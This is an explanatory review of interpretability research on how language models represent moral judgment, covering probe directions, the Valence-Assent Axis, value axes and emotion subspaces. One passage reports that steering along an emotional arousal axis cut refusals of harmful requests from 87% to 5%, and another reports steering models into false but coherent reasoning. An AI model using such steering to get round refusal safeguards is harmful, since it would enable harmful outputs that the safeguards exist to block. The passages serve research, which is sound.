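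Estimates of the same direction also vary with the sentences sampled, which limits how high a measured cosine between two directions can be. When Reblitz-Richardson re-estimated the moral directions from resampled sentences, their average cosine with the originals was only about 0.74 to 0.80 in the model's early layers. A cosine of 0.8 between morality and manners might therefore be as high as the data allow.

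### How directions can disagree while their readings agree

To compare two directions, some researchers record the hidden states for many sentences, find each state's position along both directions, and calculate the correlation between the two sets of positions. This correlation can be very different from the cosine between the directions.

For example, hidden states might consist of three uncorrelated numbers with variances 100, 1 and 1. Two directions of length one, *u* = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and *v* = (0.6, 0, 0.8), both depend on the first number but otherwise depend on different ones. Their cosine is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, an angle of about 69 degrees. The variance of the positions along each direction is 0.36 × 100 + 0.64 × 1 = 36.64, and the covariance between the two sets of positions is 0.36 × 100 = 36, so their correlation is 36/36.64, or about 0.98. The correlation is this high because the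 first number accounts for nearly all the variance along both directions.

In general, if Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states, the correlation is

*u*ᵀΣ*v* / √(*u*ᵀΣ*u* × *v*ᵀΣ*v*).

Mahalanobis cosine similarity is the ordinary cosine with extra weight on the dimensions in which the data vary most. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, found that it predicts how well probes work on new data sets much better than the ordinary cosine does. It accounted for at least 93% of the variation in every condition they tested, whereas the ordinary cosine accounted for as little as 6%. The relationship was weaker for directions calculated as a difference between two averages, a common way to build steering vectors.

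A high correlation is less useful for predicting what an intervention will do. In the example, adding 3*u* to a hidden state moves it by 3 along *u* but by only 1.08 along *v*. Ablating *u* leaves 42% of the variance along *v*, so a probe using *v* might still work. The correlation may also have nothing to do with values. If the first number recorded sentence length, a moral direction and a manners direction that both partly tracked length would seem almost identical.

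Lu and colleagues report correlations of 0.964 and 0.995 between the readings of axes from different tasks. The readings therefore agree closely on the items tested, but the axes could still point in noticeably different directions.

### Choosing what to compare moral judgment with

What an experiment can show depends on what it compares. Comparing moral with neutral text can show that a model distinguishes the two. But a sentence about mocking a child, unlike one about a bus timetable, involves people, suffering and blame, and a probe could be detecting any of these.

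Moral wrongs are often upsetting, so a supposed moral direction could instead largely be the axis of pleasant and unpleasant emotion from *Nine Emotion Centroids*. Comparing moral text with emotional text that involves no wrongdoing can show whether the model represents more than emotion. Liga and colleagues wrote phrases that suit this comparison, such as winning or losing the raffle at a village fair. Reblitz-Richardson names this kind of control as the main one missing from the OLMo experiments.

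Breaches of other norms, such as etiquette, are a closer comparison for moral wrongs. Snubbing a host and mocking a child are both actions that other people can criticise. If a component responds to the mockery but not the snub, neither the presence of a person nor the judging of conduct can explain the difference. This comparison tests whether the model uses something specific to morality, beyond what it uses to judge behaviour in general.

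A separate question is whether calling an act wrong has the same internal basis in a model as choosing against it. One direction could underlie the model's judgments of both morality and manners, while another underlies the mostly non-moral task choices that Gilg and colleagues recorded.

Any comparison between moral and non-moral examples has to use matched wording. In Llama-3.2-1B, Liga and colleagues found that copying the output of an average attention head changed the answer 2.25 times as much for moral pairs as for control pairs about things like the weather. But those controls also used different sentence endings and answer words. With control pairs about other norms that used the same endings and answer words as the moral pairs, the ratio was 1.03, so the mismatched wording had made almost every head seem somewhat specific to morality.

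### The dispute over moral and conventional rules

Psychologists have good reason to treat other norms as the strictest control, because their main theories disagree about whether people think about moral norms differently from other norms. Lawrence Kohlberg and Jean Piaget thought young children see all rules in much the same way. Turiel concluded from his experiments with children that morality and convention are distinct domains of thought from an early age.

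Kelly and Stich (2008), in *Two Theories About the Cognitive Architecture Underlying Morality*, turned Turiel's view into a testable model. In this model, the mind has one store for rules about harm, justice and rights, and another for conventional rules, each with its own information about how such rules work. The model therefore predicts that people's answers to different questions about a rule will be linked. For example, someone who says that a rule holds regardless of what authorities say should also say that it applies everywhere and that breaking it is serious, and should justify it by harm, justice or rights.

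Sripada and Stich (2012) present the rival theory in *A Framework for the Psychology of Norms*, first published in 2006. They propose that people have innate mechanisms for learning their community's norms. A single database stores these norms, including rules against violence and rules about food, dress and burial, and all of them motivate people to comply and to punish violators. Kelly and Stich point out that, on this theory, a person's answers about a rule need not follow a fixed pattern. Someone could hold that a rule is independent of authority but applies only locally, or that breaking it is wrong but harms nobody.

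Some evidence favours the single database. Haidt and colleagues asked people in Philadelphia and two Brazilian cities about acts such as privately cleaning a toilet with the national flag. Poorer participants in both countries often judged these acts seriously wrong everywhere, even when they agreed that nobody was harmed. In *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007) asked about harms more serious than schoolyard ones, including whipping and slavery, and found that answers differed markedly from Turiel's moral pattern.

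But in his study, Haidt asked about punishment and left out Turiel's question about authority, and critics have challenged the methods of Kelly and colleagues. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is still very much an open question whether Turiel's pattern identifies moral judgments. In *Dissolving the Moral-Conventional Distinction*, Sackris goes further and doubts that moral judgment is a distinctive kind of judgment.

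Both theories can accept that people respond differently to an assault and a bus timetable, so comparing a moral case with a neutral one cannot decide between them. They disagree about whether an assault and a breach of manners engage different mechanisms. Language models need not resemble people, but the comparison between an assault and a breach of manners is also the clearest test of whether they have a separate mechanism for moral judgment.

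The kind of non-moral norm compared with morality also matters. Sripada and Stich's norm database excludes rules that people follow only out of prudence, so in their theory manners are closer to morality than prudence is. Averaging over all non-moral norms could hide a difference like this.

Emotion and harm can complicate even this comparison. The philosopher Shaun Nichols asked people about a dinner guest who spits in his glass before drinking from it. Participants tended to treat this like a moral transgression and to say it would be wrong even if the hosts allowed it. Nichols concluded that strong emotion, in this case disgust, sets some norms apart. But when Edward Royzman and colleagues repeated the experiment, 71% of participants said the act negatively affected the other guests, so harm could explain the result instead.

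Liga and colleagues reduce the problem with pairs of phrases that share a scenario but differ in who bears the consequences. Driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt is mainly a moral matter, while leaving your own unfastened is mainly a matter of prudence. Because the danger and nearly all the words are the same, there are far fewer nonmoral differences than usual that a supposedly moral component could be detecting instead of morality.

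## Looking for a single axis behind all evaluation

Lu, Song and Wang searched most directly for a general evaluation axis. They call their candidate the Valence-Assent Axis because they believe it represents both how good something is (valence) and whether the model accepts a claim (assent). If they are right, a model's hidden state moves along the same axis when the model opposes a policy, calls a headline gloomy or marks a sum as incorrect.

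### Finding the Valence-Assent Axis

The researchers used 175 value statements on 40 topics, such as "Abortion should be a legal option." Their main model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, responded to each statement in two formats. In one it answered A for support or B for opposition, and in the other it gave a rating from 0 to 9. They recorded the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answered.

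They then applied principal component analysis to the hidden states for 134 of the statements, chosen so that the model supported about as many as it opposed. This method finds the line along which the hidden states vary most, called the first principal component, without using the model's decisions. At layer 28, a statement's position along this line had a correlation of 0.892 with the model's decision, but the line accounted for only 26.3% of the variance in the hidden states. The second component seemed to reflect how intense the evaluation was.

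Seven more instruction-tuned models, from the Qwen2.5, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, had a similar axis. The full set of eight ranged from 3 to 72 billion parameters. The best layer was between 42% and 74% of the way through each model.

### Where the axis transfers

Lu and colleagues steered the models along the axis while the models judged whether news headlines were positive or negative. Moving the hidden state towards the "support" end made the judgments more positive in all eight models. Steering also increased support for the original value statements, but this was partly guaranteed because the researchers had chosen a range of steering strengths over which average support rose steadily.

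In another test, the model chose between two words, such as "Correct" and "Incorrect", with almost no context. Steering changed these choices but had no such effect on neutral pairs such as "Banana" and "Apple". The researchers varied which word came first, so a preference for the first option cannot explain the result.

They also built separate axes from three other tasks: simple sums, classifying 80 words as positive or negative, and judging claims about alphabetical order, such as whether "a" comes before "b". In Qwen2.5-14B, positions along all three axes correlated very closely with positions along the original one, with a correlation of 0.988 for the sums axis.

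Finally, the models wrote out their reasoning before answering factual questions, such as whether more than 20% of Americans have passports. When the researchers steered against the correct answer, all eight models became more likely to reach a false conclusion and support it with false claims. Lu and colleagues call this a coherent hallucination, and conclude that the axis causes the models to reason in support of a verdict.

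The detailed results support this conclusion less well. Compared with no steering, steering at full strength against the truth multiplied the odds of a coherent hallucination, relative to sound reasoning, by about 20. It multiplied the odds of false reasoning that contradicted the answer by about 18, and of correct reasoning that contradicted the answer by about 15. Steering therefore increased all three kinds of error by similar factors, and did not especially favour reasoning that fitted the answer.

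### How closely the directions align

Positions along two directions can correlate highly even when the directions differ considerably, as the earlier projection calculation showed. In their supplement, Lu and colleagues also compare the directions themselves by correlating the vectors' components. This correlation is close to the cosine between the vectors if each vector's components average about zero.

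| Axis compared with the one from A/B answers to value statements | Correlation of positions, Qwen2.5-14B | Correlation of directions, Qwen2.5-14B | Correlation of directions, all eight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive and negative words | 0.964 | 0.556 | 0.327 to 0.684 |
| Alphabetical order | 0.995 | 0.640 | 0.382 to 0.804 |
| Value statements rated from 0 to 9 | Not given | 0.761 | 0.703 to 0.852 |

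If these figures are treated as cosines, the main axis is about 56 degrees from the word axis and 50 degrees from the alphabetical one. Unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles, so the main axis is far closer to both than chance would predict, but too far from either to count as the same direction.

The correlation in the last row, where the statements were the same and only the answer format changed, was 0.761. This is a useful ceiling for comparing tasks, since part of the gap between them could come from format or from noise in the estimates. The results support a large shared component, but the tasks could still differ substantially.

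### Approving of something and answering "yes"

A model that approves of giving to charity and disapproves of theft would agree with both "giving to charity is good" and "theft is wrong." An approval axis would record its opposite views of the two acts, while an assent axis would record its agreement with both sentences.

| Statement | Position on an approval axis | Position on an assent axis |
|---|---|---|
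| Giving to charity is good | High | High |
| Giving to charity is bad | High | Low |
| Theft is good | Low | Low |
| Theft is bad | Low | High |

The two axes give the same reading for the first and third statements, so only the reversed statements can separate them. A direction derived from support and opposition may therefore have little to do with goodness, especially when researchers read it at the token where the answer forms. The largest difference among the hidden states there could well be which answer the model is about to give.

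The alphabetical task offers some evidence that this happened. Lu and colleagues measured how well positions along the axis separated a model's answers of "right" from its answers of "wrong". Their score, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen member of one group ranks above a randomly chosen member of the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Gemma-2-9B judged only 51% of the claims correctly. Positions along the axis separated its two answers perfectly, but separated true claims from false ones with a score of only 0.706.

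Qwen2.5-72B was an exception. Its axis separated true claims from false ones (0.999) better than it separated the model's own answers (0.938), so the axis can contain information about truth that the model's answers don't reflect. Lu and colleagues describe the axis as a signal for endorsing or rejecting a proposition, so evidence that it tracks assent is compatible with their theory. But this is much weaker evidence that morality, manners and prudence share a measure of goodness, because a model could evaluate each separately and still use one mechanism to say "yes" or "no".

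Changing the answer letters is a poor test for this problem. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trained simple linear readouts, similar to probes, on the hidden states of models including Qwen2.5-14B just before they answered. A readout trained on "yes" and "no" answers worked almost as well when the model had to answer with letters, even when the order of the letters was reversed. But when a readout trained on "Is the proposed answer correct?" was tested on "Is the proposed answer incorrect?", its score fell from 0.815 to 0.650.

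Reversing the question had a larger effect on judgments about whether a response was safe, reducing the score to 0.480, about the level of guessing. This suggests that the readout tracked a mixture of safety and the answer "yes". A readout of safety alone would have kept its score, while one that tracked only "yes" would have ranked the responses backwards, provided the model answered the reversed question well.

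To separate a model's judgment from its answer, Jang and colleagues compared hidden states for the same input under different instructions. The differences lay mainly in a few directions, typically about eight. When they removed these directions from the readout, its score on the reversed safety question rose to 0.891. The models did contain a judgment distinct from the answer, and it was already readable in earlier layers. The Valence-Assent Axis has not passed such a test, because Lu and colleagues' published prompts contain no reversed questions or reversed meanings for "right" and "wrong".

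The choice of layer also matters. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that truth probes in early layers mostly pick up whether a sentence is affirmative or negated. By the middle layers, a direction that works for both kinds of sentence is stronger. Lu and colleagues' use of middle layers may therefore avoid confusing a statement's wording with its truth, but it would not separate a judgment from the answer that expresses it.

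### What steering can and cannot separate

Lu and colleagues counted steering as aligned with the truth if it pushed the model towards "support" on a true statement or away from it on a false one. A direction that only made affirmative answers more likely would produce the same pattern. Steering along it would improve accuracy on true statements, and steering against it would improve accuracy on false ones.

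*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes this problem in experiments with truth directions, including a replication in Qwen2.5-14B. Pushing one way made the model more likely to answer truthfully when the correct answer was 1 and less likely when it was 0, and pushing the other way did the reverse. The paper concludes that this pattern cannot distinguish a truth representation that the model uses from a bias towards one answer.

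A better test presents both sides of each question. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, built a direction from the difference between disagreement and agreement in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, aiming to stop the model from agreeing with users just to please them. For each topic, Buchan gave the model contradictory opinions separately, such as "cats are better than dogs" and "dogs are better than cats".

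Steering reduced this indiscriminate agreement by 89%. It also reduced agreement with correct statements, such as that the Earth is round, but only by 14%, even though the model had agreed with both groups of statements at similar rates beforehand. The direction was therefore not specific to flattery, but it did not suppress all agreement equally.

The same design would work for moral judgment. If steering along the Valence-Assent Axis made a model agree more with both "Theft is wrong" and "Theft is acceptable", the axis would represent assent, but if it increased agreement only with the second, the axis would represent something closer to approval. The word-choice experiment is the best evidence for approval so far, because neither "Correct" nor "Incorrect" answered a yes-or-no question. However, the axis might work by making favourable words more probable.

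The link between goodness and truth also appears when the model is not answering a question, so it is probably more than a tendency to say "yes". Ying and colleagues transferred truth probes between factual, logical and ethical statements, using hidden states averaged over each statement's tokens and without asking the model for a verdict. The ethical statements described conduct, such as "I told the jury the correct information". The probes transferred successfully, which supports an overlap between ethical and factual evaluation, though the examples included no comparison of ethics with manners or prudence.

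### Adding a matched comparison

None of Lu and colleagues' tests compares moral judgments with closely matched non-moral ones. Their value statements mix moral and political issues, and their other tasks concern headlines, single words and facts. They acknowledge that they did not test aesthetic judgment, and that the axis may be the most prominent linear part of a more complicated structure. They also studied only instruction-tuned models, so they could not tell whether models learn the axis from ordinary text or from later training.

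Liga and colleagues made the missing comparison in 14 models. They used half of their phrase pairs about morality and other norms to build a verdict direction, which runs from unacceptable to acceptable conduct. They then added it at the prompt's final position, after layers a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through each model.

Three-quarters of the way through the network, adding the direction once typically raised a phrase's evaluation by 70% to 150% of the original gap between the better and worse versions. A shift of 100% would raise the evaluation of mocking a crying child to the original evaluation of comforting the child. In every model, the effect was similar for moral pairs, pairs about other norms and descriptive pairs. The effect therefore transferred to descriptive pairs, which the researchers had not used to build the direction.

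This is stronger evidence than Lu and colleagues' that moral verdicts share a route with other verdicts, and it is harder to attribute to differences in wording. But the direction acted where the model was about to choose an evaluative word, and it raised the evaluation of both the better and the worse version. It could therefore represent goodness, or a tendency late in processing to choose favourable words. Moral and non-moral information could still take separate routes before that point.

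### A value axis for being on the right track

In reinforcement learning, "value" usually means the total reward an agent can expect from its current position, with later rewards counting for less. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked for something similar in Qwen3-8B, a direction that encodes the model's estimate of whether its current approach will succeed.

They built it from 300 synthetic conversations in which an assistant had to rewrite paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash. After each attempt, the user replied with +1 or −1. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the assistant's side so that the assistant discovered the rule at a chosen paragraph and from then on satisfied it on the first attempt. The researchers recorded Qwen3-8B's hidden states as it processed these conversations.

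The comparison took place within the first paragraph after the discovery. Suppose the assistant writes "I just ate a sandwich – and I absolutely loved it." Before the dash, it has not yet met the requirement. After the dash, it has. The researchers averaged the hidden states after that point, subtracted the average before it, and then averaged these differences across conversations:

*v* = average over conversations of (mean *h* after success − mean *h* before success).

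At layers 21 and 22, the resulting direction separated the two parts of a paragraph with an AUROC above 0.95 for 25 rules not used to build it. However, the tokens after success also come later in the paragraph, so the direction could partly reflect position. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their axis may include accidental features of the synthetic conversations, so its behaviour on other tasks matters more than this score.

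On competition maths problems, steering the model towards high value made it more confident that its partial solution would lead to the right answer. It also backtracked less, using fewer phrases such as "Wait" or "I made a mistake". Steering towards low value made it backtrack more. On programming problems, the model wrote shorter solutions with fewer comments when steered towards high value, and longer ones with rambling explanations when steered towards low value.

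The researchers included the reversed question missing from Lu and colleagues' work. Steering towards high value produced more "yes" answers when they asked whether the solution was correct and fewer when they asked whether it was incorrect, so the direction does not simply promote "yes".

### How preference training changed the value axis

Jiang and colleagues then used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. They trained 50 versions of Qwen3-8B, each to pick one particular word, such as "grapefruit", from a short list. On average, a model chose its assigned word 27% of the time before training and 88% after.

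The training made no reference to the value axis, but afterwards the preferred word had the highest reading on it among the options in 36.2% of trials, up from 21%. The change carried over to ordinary sentences containing the word. It also affected unrelated work. When the researchers told a model to use its preferred word in variable names, it wrote code with fewer comments, as it did when they steered it towards high value. Models trained to avoid a word showed the opposite effect.

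A further experiment suggests that the axis represents the model's confidence in its own behaviour rather than its preferences. After training, the preferred word's reading rose when the word appeared in the assistant's response but barely changed when it appeared among the options in the user's message. In the untrained model, steering the word's hidden states in the user's message towards high value did not make the model choose it more often.

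A second direction, which the researchers call the boundary axis, behaved differently. They built it by comparing the paragraph in which the assistant first satisfied the rule with the next paragraph, which followed the first positive feedback. After preference training, the preferred word scored higher on this axis in both the response and the user's message. Steering the word in the user's message along the axis raised how often the untrained model chose it from 37.7% to 44.1%. Jiang and colleagues interpret the axis as a general measure of how good something is, meaning how likely it is to earn approval. The test used only ten preferred words, but it suggests that even one model may have several directions that could plausibly be called "value".

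Expected success differs from moral goodness because immoral plans can succeed. A model could have a high reading while helping with a fraud that seemed likely to work, or while condemning the fraud if it was confident that condemnation was the right response. In ordinary user prompts, the highest readings came from narrow tasks such as extracting figures from a document, and some of the lowest came from politically sensitive questions such as "is Taiwan China?" The base model lacked this pattern, so later training probably taught the model which requests it could answer with confidence.

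### Whether the two axes coincide

Jiang and colleagues do not compare their direction with the Valence-Assent Axis. Their direction comes from Qwen3-8B, which was not among Lu and colleagues' eight models, so the published vectors are in different hidden-state spaces and the cosine between them would not be meaningful. Comparing the two would require building both in the same model.

The reversed question is a reason to think that expected success and assent differ. A model that confidently rejects a false claim should have a high reading for expected success but a low one for assent. If the Valence-Assent Axis instead followed the model's confidence when the question changed from "correct" to "incorrect", the two readings would be much more alike than their names suggest.

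Other research links expected success to pleasant and unpleasant emotion. *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* describes models trained in a maze with symbols chosen to have no emotional meaning. The direction for punished moves aligned with negative emotion concepts and promoted words about failure. The paper proposes that the axis represents an estimate of how well or badly the model is doing at its goals. This estimate resembles Jiang and colleagues' value but also has valence.

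*Same Outcome, Different Readout* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows why such a resemblance is not enough to identify a direction. In its text maze, an unavoidable wind carried the model onto a square worth +15 or −15 points. In some runs, an announcement told the model in advance where the wind would take it. A direction for good and bad outcomes worked whether the game reported the score as a number or in words. But the results differed between announced and unannounced runs in Qwen3-8B, the model that Jiang and colleagues used. A direction built from the announced runs scored 0.827 on those runs and only 0.598 on the unannounced ones, even though the game reported the score in both.

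The direction also failed an ablation test in the smaller Qwen3-4B, where removing it left the effect of good and bad announcements almost intact. Adding it did change 3.8% of moves, compared with at most 1% for random directions. After further training in the maze, removing it from three layers reduced the effect of the announcements by 19%, compared with 2% before that training. Lu and colleagues did not report removing their axis, so whether models normally depend on it is still untested.

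## Measuring how directions for moral content relate

Early attempts to find morality in language models looked for a single direction from right to wrong. In *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021) put verbs such as "steal", "lie", "love" and "help" into questions like "Should I lie?" They used BERT, an early language model, to turn each question into a vector, then found the first principal component of these vectors. Acceptable acts lay towards one end and unacceptable acts towards the other, so the researchers called this component the moral direction.

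Twenty-nine students and 234 online participants also answered the questions. An act's position along the direction had a correlation of 0.78 with the students' answers and 0.79 with the online participants' answers. Scores also depended on context. On a scale from −1 to 1, "killing people" scored −1.0 and "killing time" 0.4. Some scores were odd, such as −0.6 for eating meat, which most online participants accepted.

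The result depended partly on the choice of verbs, which the researchers had taken from earlier lists of positive, neutral and negative actions. When they used random verbs instead, the first component accounted for about 15% of the variance rather than 26%, and its correlation with people's answers was moderate at best. The method also depended on how a model represents a sentence. *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models* (2022) reports that multilingual models matched human ratings well only when they had been built to capture the meaning of whole sentences.

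BERT's direction separates what people should do from what they shouldn't, so it is a verdict direction. But it may not be specifically moral. The test questions also covered greeting guests, having savings and having fun, and all three scored above zero, as they would on a general evaluation axis.

More recent work mostly studies how a model distinguishes one kind of moral content from another, or from non-moral content, and the directions it finds represent topics. A model could have many topic directions and still use one verdict direction for everything, so the newer findings add to the earlier account without refuting it.

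### Six directions for six moral foundations

Haidt and other psychologists developed Moral Foundations Theory, which divides moral concerns into six foundations: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson trained a separate probe for each foundation on the base model OLMo-2 1B. Each probe was trained on 32 pairs of sentences. One sentence in each pair concerned the foundation, and the other was neutral but matched it in length, syntax and subject. The probe learned to distinguish the two from the model's hidden states, averaged over all tokens, and its weights gave the direction for that foundation.

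All six probes reached 100% accuracy at their best layer, although the test sets were tiny. The directions themselves could have been related in three ways:

- **Collapse:** The six directions nearly coincide, with cosines close to 1. The model registers that a text concerns morality, but not which kind.
- **Isolation:** The directions are at right angles, with cosines close to 0. The model treats the foundations as unrelated topics.
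- **Integration:** The directions are distinct but have a common component, so their cosines are positive and well below 1.

The average cosine between pairs of directions was about 0.26, an angle of 75 degrees, so Reblitz-Richardson describes the result as integration. At layer 7 the cosines ranged from 0.19 for care and authority to 0.33 for loyalty and authority. Each direction is about 52 degrees from the average of all six, compared with 66 degrees for six unrelated directions, so the common component is real but modest. A larger OLMo model and one with a different architecture gave similar results, but both came from the same developer and were trained on similar text.

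### What an average cosine of 0.26 means

| Six directions | Average cosine |
|---|---|
| Random directions | About 0 |
| Non-moral properties, each with its own neutral twins | 0.013 |
| Moral foundations, each with its own neutral twins | 0.26 |
| Non-moral properties, all with the same neutral sentences | 0.53 |

An earlier version of the paper compared the moral directions only with random ones, so the common component could have been a by-product of the neutral sentences, the problem described earlier. If the moral probes had shared one neutral pool, an average of 0.26 would not have been evidence of a common moral component. They used matched twins instead, so the baseline for that average is 0.013.

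The comparison has its own weakness, because the six non-moral properties (sentiment, register, grammaticality, tense, number and topic) have little to do with one another, while the six foundations are all branches of one subject. Directions for six branches of medicine or six sports might also share a common component, even with matched twins. The 0.013 baseline therefore rules out an artefact of the neutral sentences, but it doesn't show that models organise morality differently from any other broad subject.

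The directions also depend heavily on the sentences used to build them. Reblitz-Richardson rebuilt them in OLMo-2 7B from 30 vignettes that other researchers had written and validated. The old and new directions for the same foundation had a cosine of only 0.07 to 0.21, while directions for different foundations built from the original sentences averaged about 0.41 by the same method. The new estimates are noisy because they use only five vignettes per foundation, which would lower the agreement. Even so, the exact angles shouldn't be treated as fixed properties of how the model represents morality.

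### How the arrangement develops during training

Reblitz-Richardson measured the directions in 37 published copies of OLMo-2 1B saved throughout its early training. Before training, the average cosine between them was 0.06 and the probes did no better than chance. The cosine rose to 0.18 after 1,000 steps and peaked at 0.34 after 5,000, when the probes were 97% accurate. It then fell gradually to 0.29 by step 36,000. The model seems to learn early what moral sentences have in common, then separate the foundations a little further. This all happened while it was learning to predict text, before any training to follow instructions or refuse requests.

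The directions did not cluster as Moral Foundations Theory predicts. The theory groups care, fairness and liberty as protecting individuals, and loyalty, authority and sanctity as holding groups together, but care and sanctity fell into the same cluster at 10 of the 16 layers. The statistical test for the predicted clusters had almost no power. There are only ten ways to split six foundations into two groups of three, so even a perfect match would give *p* = 0.10, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

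### Dilemmas and their component foundations

When a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more agony, care conflicts with authority. Reblitz-Richardson generated 20 dilemmas for each of the 15 pairs of foundations and trained a probe for each pair to tell its dilemmas from neutral sentences. If the model represented a dilemma simply as a mixture of its two foundations, the probe's direction would lie in the plane that contains the two foundations' directions.

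Let *d* be a dilemma direction of length one, and let *e*₁ and *e*₂ be two directions of length one, at right angles, that span the plane. The fraction of *d* inside the plane is

*S* = (*d* · *e*₁)² + (*d* · *e*₂)².

At the best layer for each pair, *S* averaged 0.118, so about 12% of a dilemma direction lay in the plane of its own foundations. The figure was 4.4% for planes of foundations that the dilemma didn't involve, and 0.1% for random directions. A dilemma direction is therefore related to its component foundations, but about 88% of it lies outside their plane.

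The two foundations contributed about equally to the 12%. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that the model represents the conflict itself rather than a judgment about who is right. The experiment can't establish this, because the probes were trained to separate dilemmas from neutral text. They could have found the same direction whether the model represented the nurse as right, represented her as wrong or represented no judgment of her at all.

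Much of the remaining 88% may have little to do with conflict either. The dilemmas were short narratives, while the foundation sentences were plain statements. The dilemma directions at first clustered apart from the foundation directions. When Reblitz-Richardson kept only the part of each direction that lies in the space spanned by the six foundation directions, the dilemma directions grouped with related foundations, which suggests that the initial separation reflected a difference in style. Noise probably contributes too, since each dilemma probe had only 16 training pairs.

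### Emotional charge as a rival explanation

Reblitz-Richardson did not run the control with emotional but non-moral sentences, so the common component of the six foundations could also be emotional charge. Sentiment was one of the six non-moral properties, but the average cosine among those six doesn't measure how close sentiment is to the moral directions.

*Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) makes the worry harder to dismiss. It derived directions for 27 emotions from a large collection of labelled texts. In Llama 3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, these directions formed a rough circle on a plane whose axes were valence (unpleasant to pleasant) and arousal (calm to activated). The directions differed mainly in valence.

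Steering along these axes changed refusals as well as tone. On one set of harmful requests, increasing arousal cut the refusal rate from 87% to 5%, while random directions had no systematic effect. Judged only by its effect on refusals, the arousal axis could be mistaken for a moral direction. In the simpler mechanism that Sun and colleagues suggest, words typical of refusals, such as "sorry", lie in a different part of the plane from words typical of compliance, so moving along an emotional axis makes one group more probable than the other. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that steering along emotion directions strongly shifts tone, with anger producing profanity and often incoherence.

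A good control has to cover arousal as well as valence. A sentence about a heroic rescue and one about a betrayal have opposite valence, but both are more emotionally intense than a sentence about a bus timetable. Neither of these emotion studies compared its directions with those for the moral foundations. Measuring the angles between the two sets of directions in one model would be an easy first step.

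Behavioural evidence also indicates that emotion affects language models' moral verdicts. Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, added an emotion to each of 4,678 contested everyday situations without changing the act. For example, the narrator buys a purebred puppy instead of adopting one, feeling either joy or remorse. Seven models rated how acceptable each version was, from 1 to 7. Pleasant emotions raised Qwen3-8B's ratings by an average of 1.21 points, and unpleasant ones lowered them by 1.15. The shifts were much smaller in GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, and human raters showed no such systematic pattern.

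Valence doesn't explain everything, because remorse tended to make acts more acceptable and relief tended to make them less acceptable. The models may treat remorse as evidence about the narrator's character. Still, if mentioning joy can shift a small model's rating by a point, valence could easily account for part of what its moral directions have in common.

### Moral violations compared with breaches of social norms

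Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, used a stricter comparison. They studied seven base models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and the instruction-tuned version of each. For every foundation except liberty, they collected about 200 one-sentence vignettes, such as one in which a girl laughs at another student who has forgotten her lines in a school play. They also collected about 200 vignettes in the same format about breaches of social norms. The direction for a foundation was

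*v* = mean *h* for the foundation's violations − mean *h* for breaches of social norms.

Because both sets describe misconduct, the direction has to reflect something more specific. In a separate check of the wording, a standard sentiment scorer gave average scores of 0.01 for social norms, 0.21 for loyalty and −0.19 for authority, so the five foundations were not uniformly more negative than social norms. This only partly addresses the problem of emotion, because the scorer rates the text rather than the model's hidden states, and a sentiment score doesn't measure arousal.

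These are again mainly topic directions, since both sets contain only violations and no good acts. They may also contain some verdict information. Moral violations are usually more serious than breaches of convention, so a direction from one to the other could partly reflect how bad an act is. Separating topic from severity would require examples of trivial moral wrongs and outrageous breaches of manners.

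Yu and colleagues tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. In all seven base models, posts about each foundation tended to lie further along its direction than posts in the social-norm baseline. The tendency was weak, with median AUROCs across these models ranging from 0.562 for loyalty to 0.611 for authority, where 0.5 is chance. These figures are somewhat inflated because they come from the layer at which each direction best separated the same posts. The distributions overlap heavily on ordinary text, although the paper describes the foundations as highly separable.

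The separation was already present in base models, and instruction tuning changed it differently in each model family. Tuning made care stand out more in Llama-3.1-8B and sanctity stand out more in Mistral-7B, but it weakened all five foundations in Qwen2.5-7B. It also made Llama's directions more consistent. In the 8-billion-parameter base model, posts about a foundation fell on the wrong side of the baseline at 33% of layers, compared with 4% after tuning.

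### Disagreement about which foundations belong together

Yu and colleagues also contrasted the foundations with one another. Loyalty and authority were close together in all 14 models. Sanctity stood apart in 12 models, and fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 models. In OLMo, loyalty and authority were also one of the closest pairs, but care and sanctity clustered together, whereas Yu and colleagues found those two the most isolated. Neither study recovered the two groups that Moral Foundations Theory predicts. The studies used different models, texts and contrasts, so there is no obvious way to tell which arrangement is more accurate.

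Yu and colleagues interpret the separate directions as support for pluralism, the view that morality has several basic dimensions, over the rival theory that all moral judgment is based on perceived harm. Directions that distinguish topics are poor evidence on this question. A harm theorist can accept that betrayal and cruelty are different subjects and still hold that people condemn both because they perceive harm. Likewise, a model could distinguish the two subjects perfectly even if its judgments of both depended on the harm they cause.

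### What the directions consist of and what they change

Yu and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find the ten features closest to each foundation's direction at the layers they examined. GPT-5.1 described the features based on web texts that strongly activated them, and human reviewers checked the descriptions. Some features near the care direction responded to physical suffering and others to atrocities or advice about compassion, but one responded to low-calorie, nutritious food and another to preventing disease, including tooth decay. The authority features included one for expert-sounding answers and another for job titles containing "assistant".

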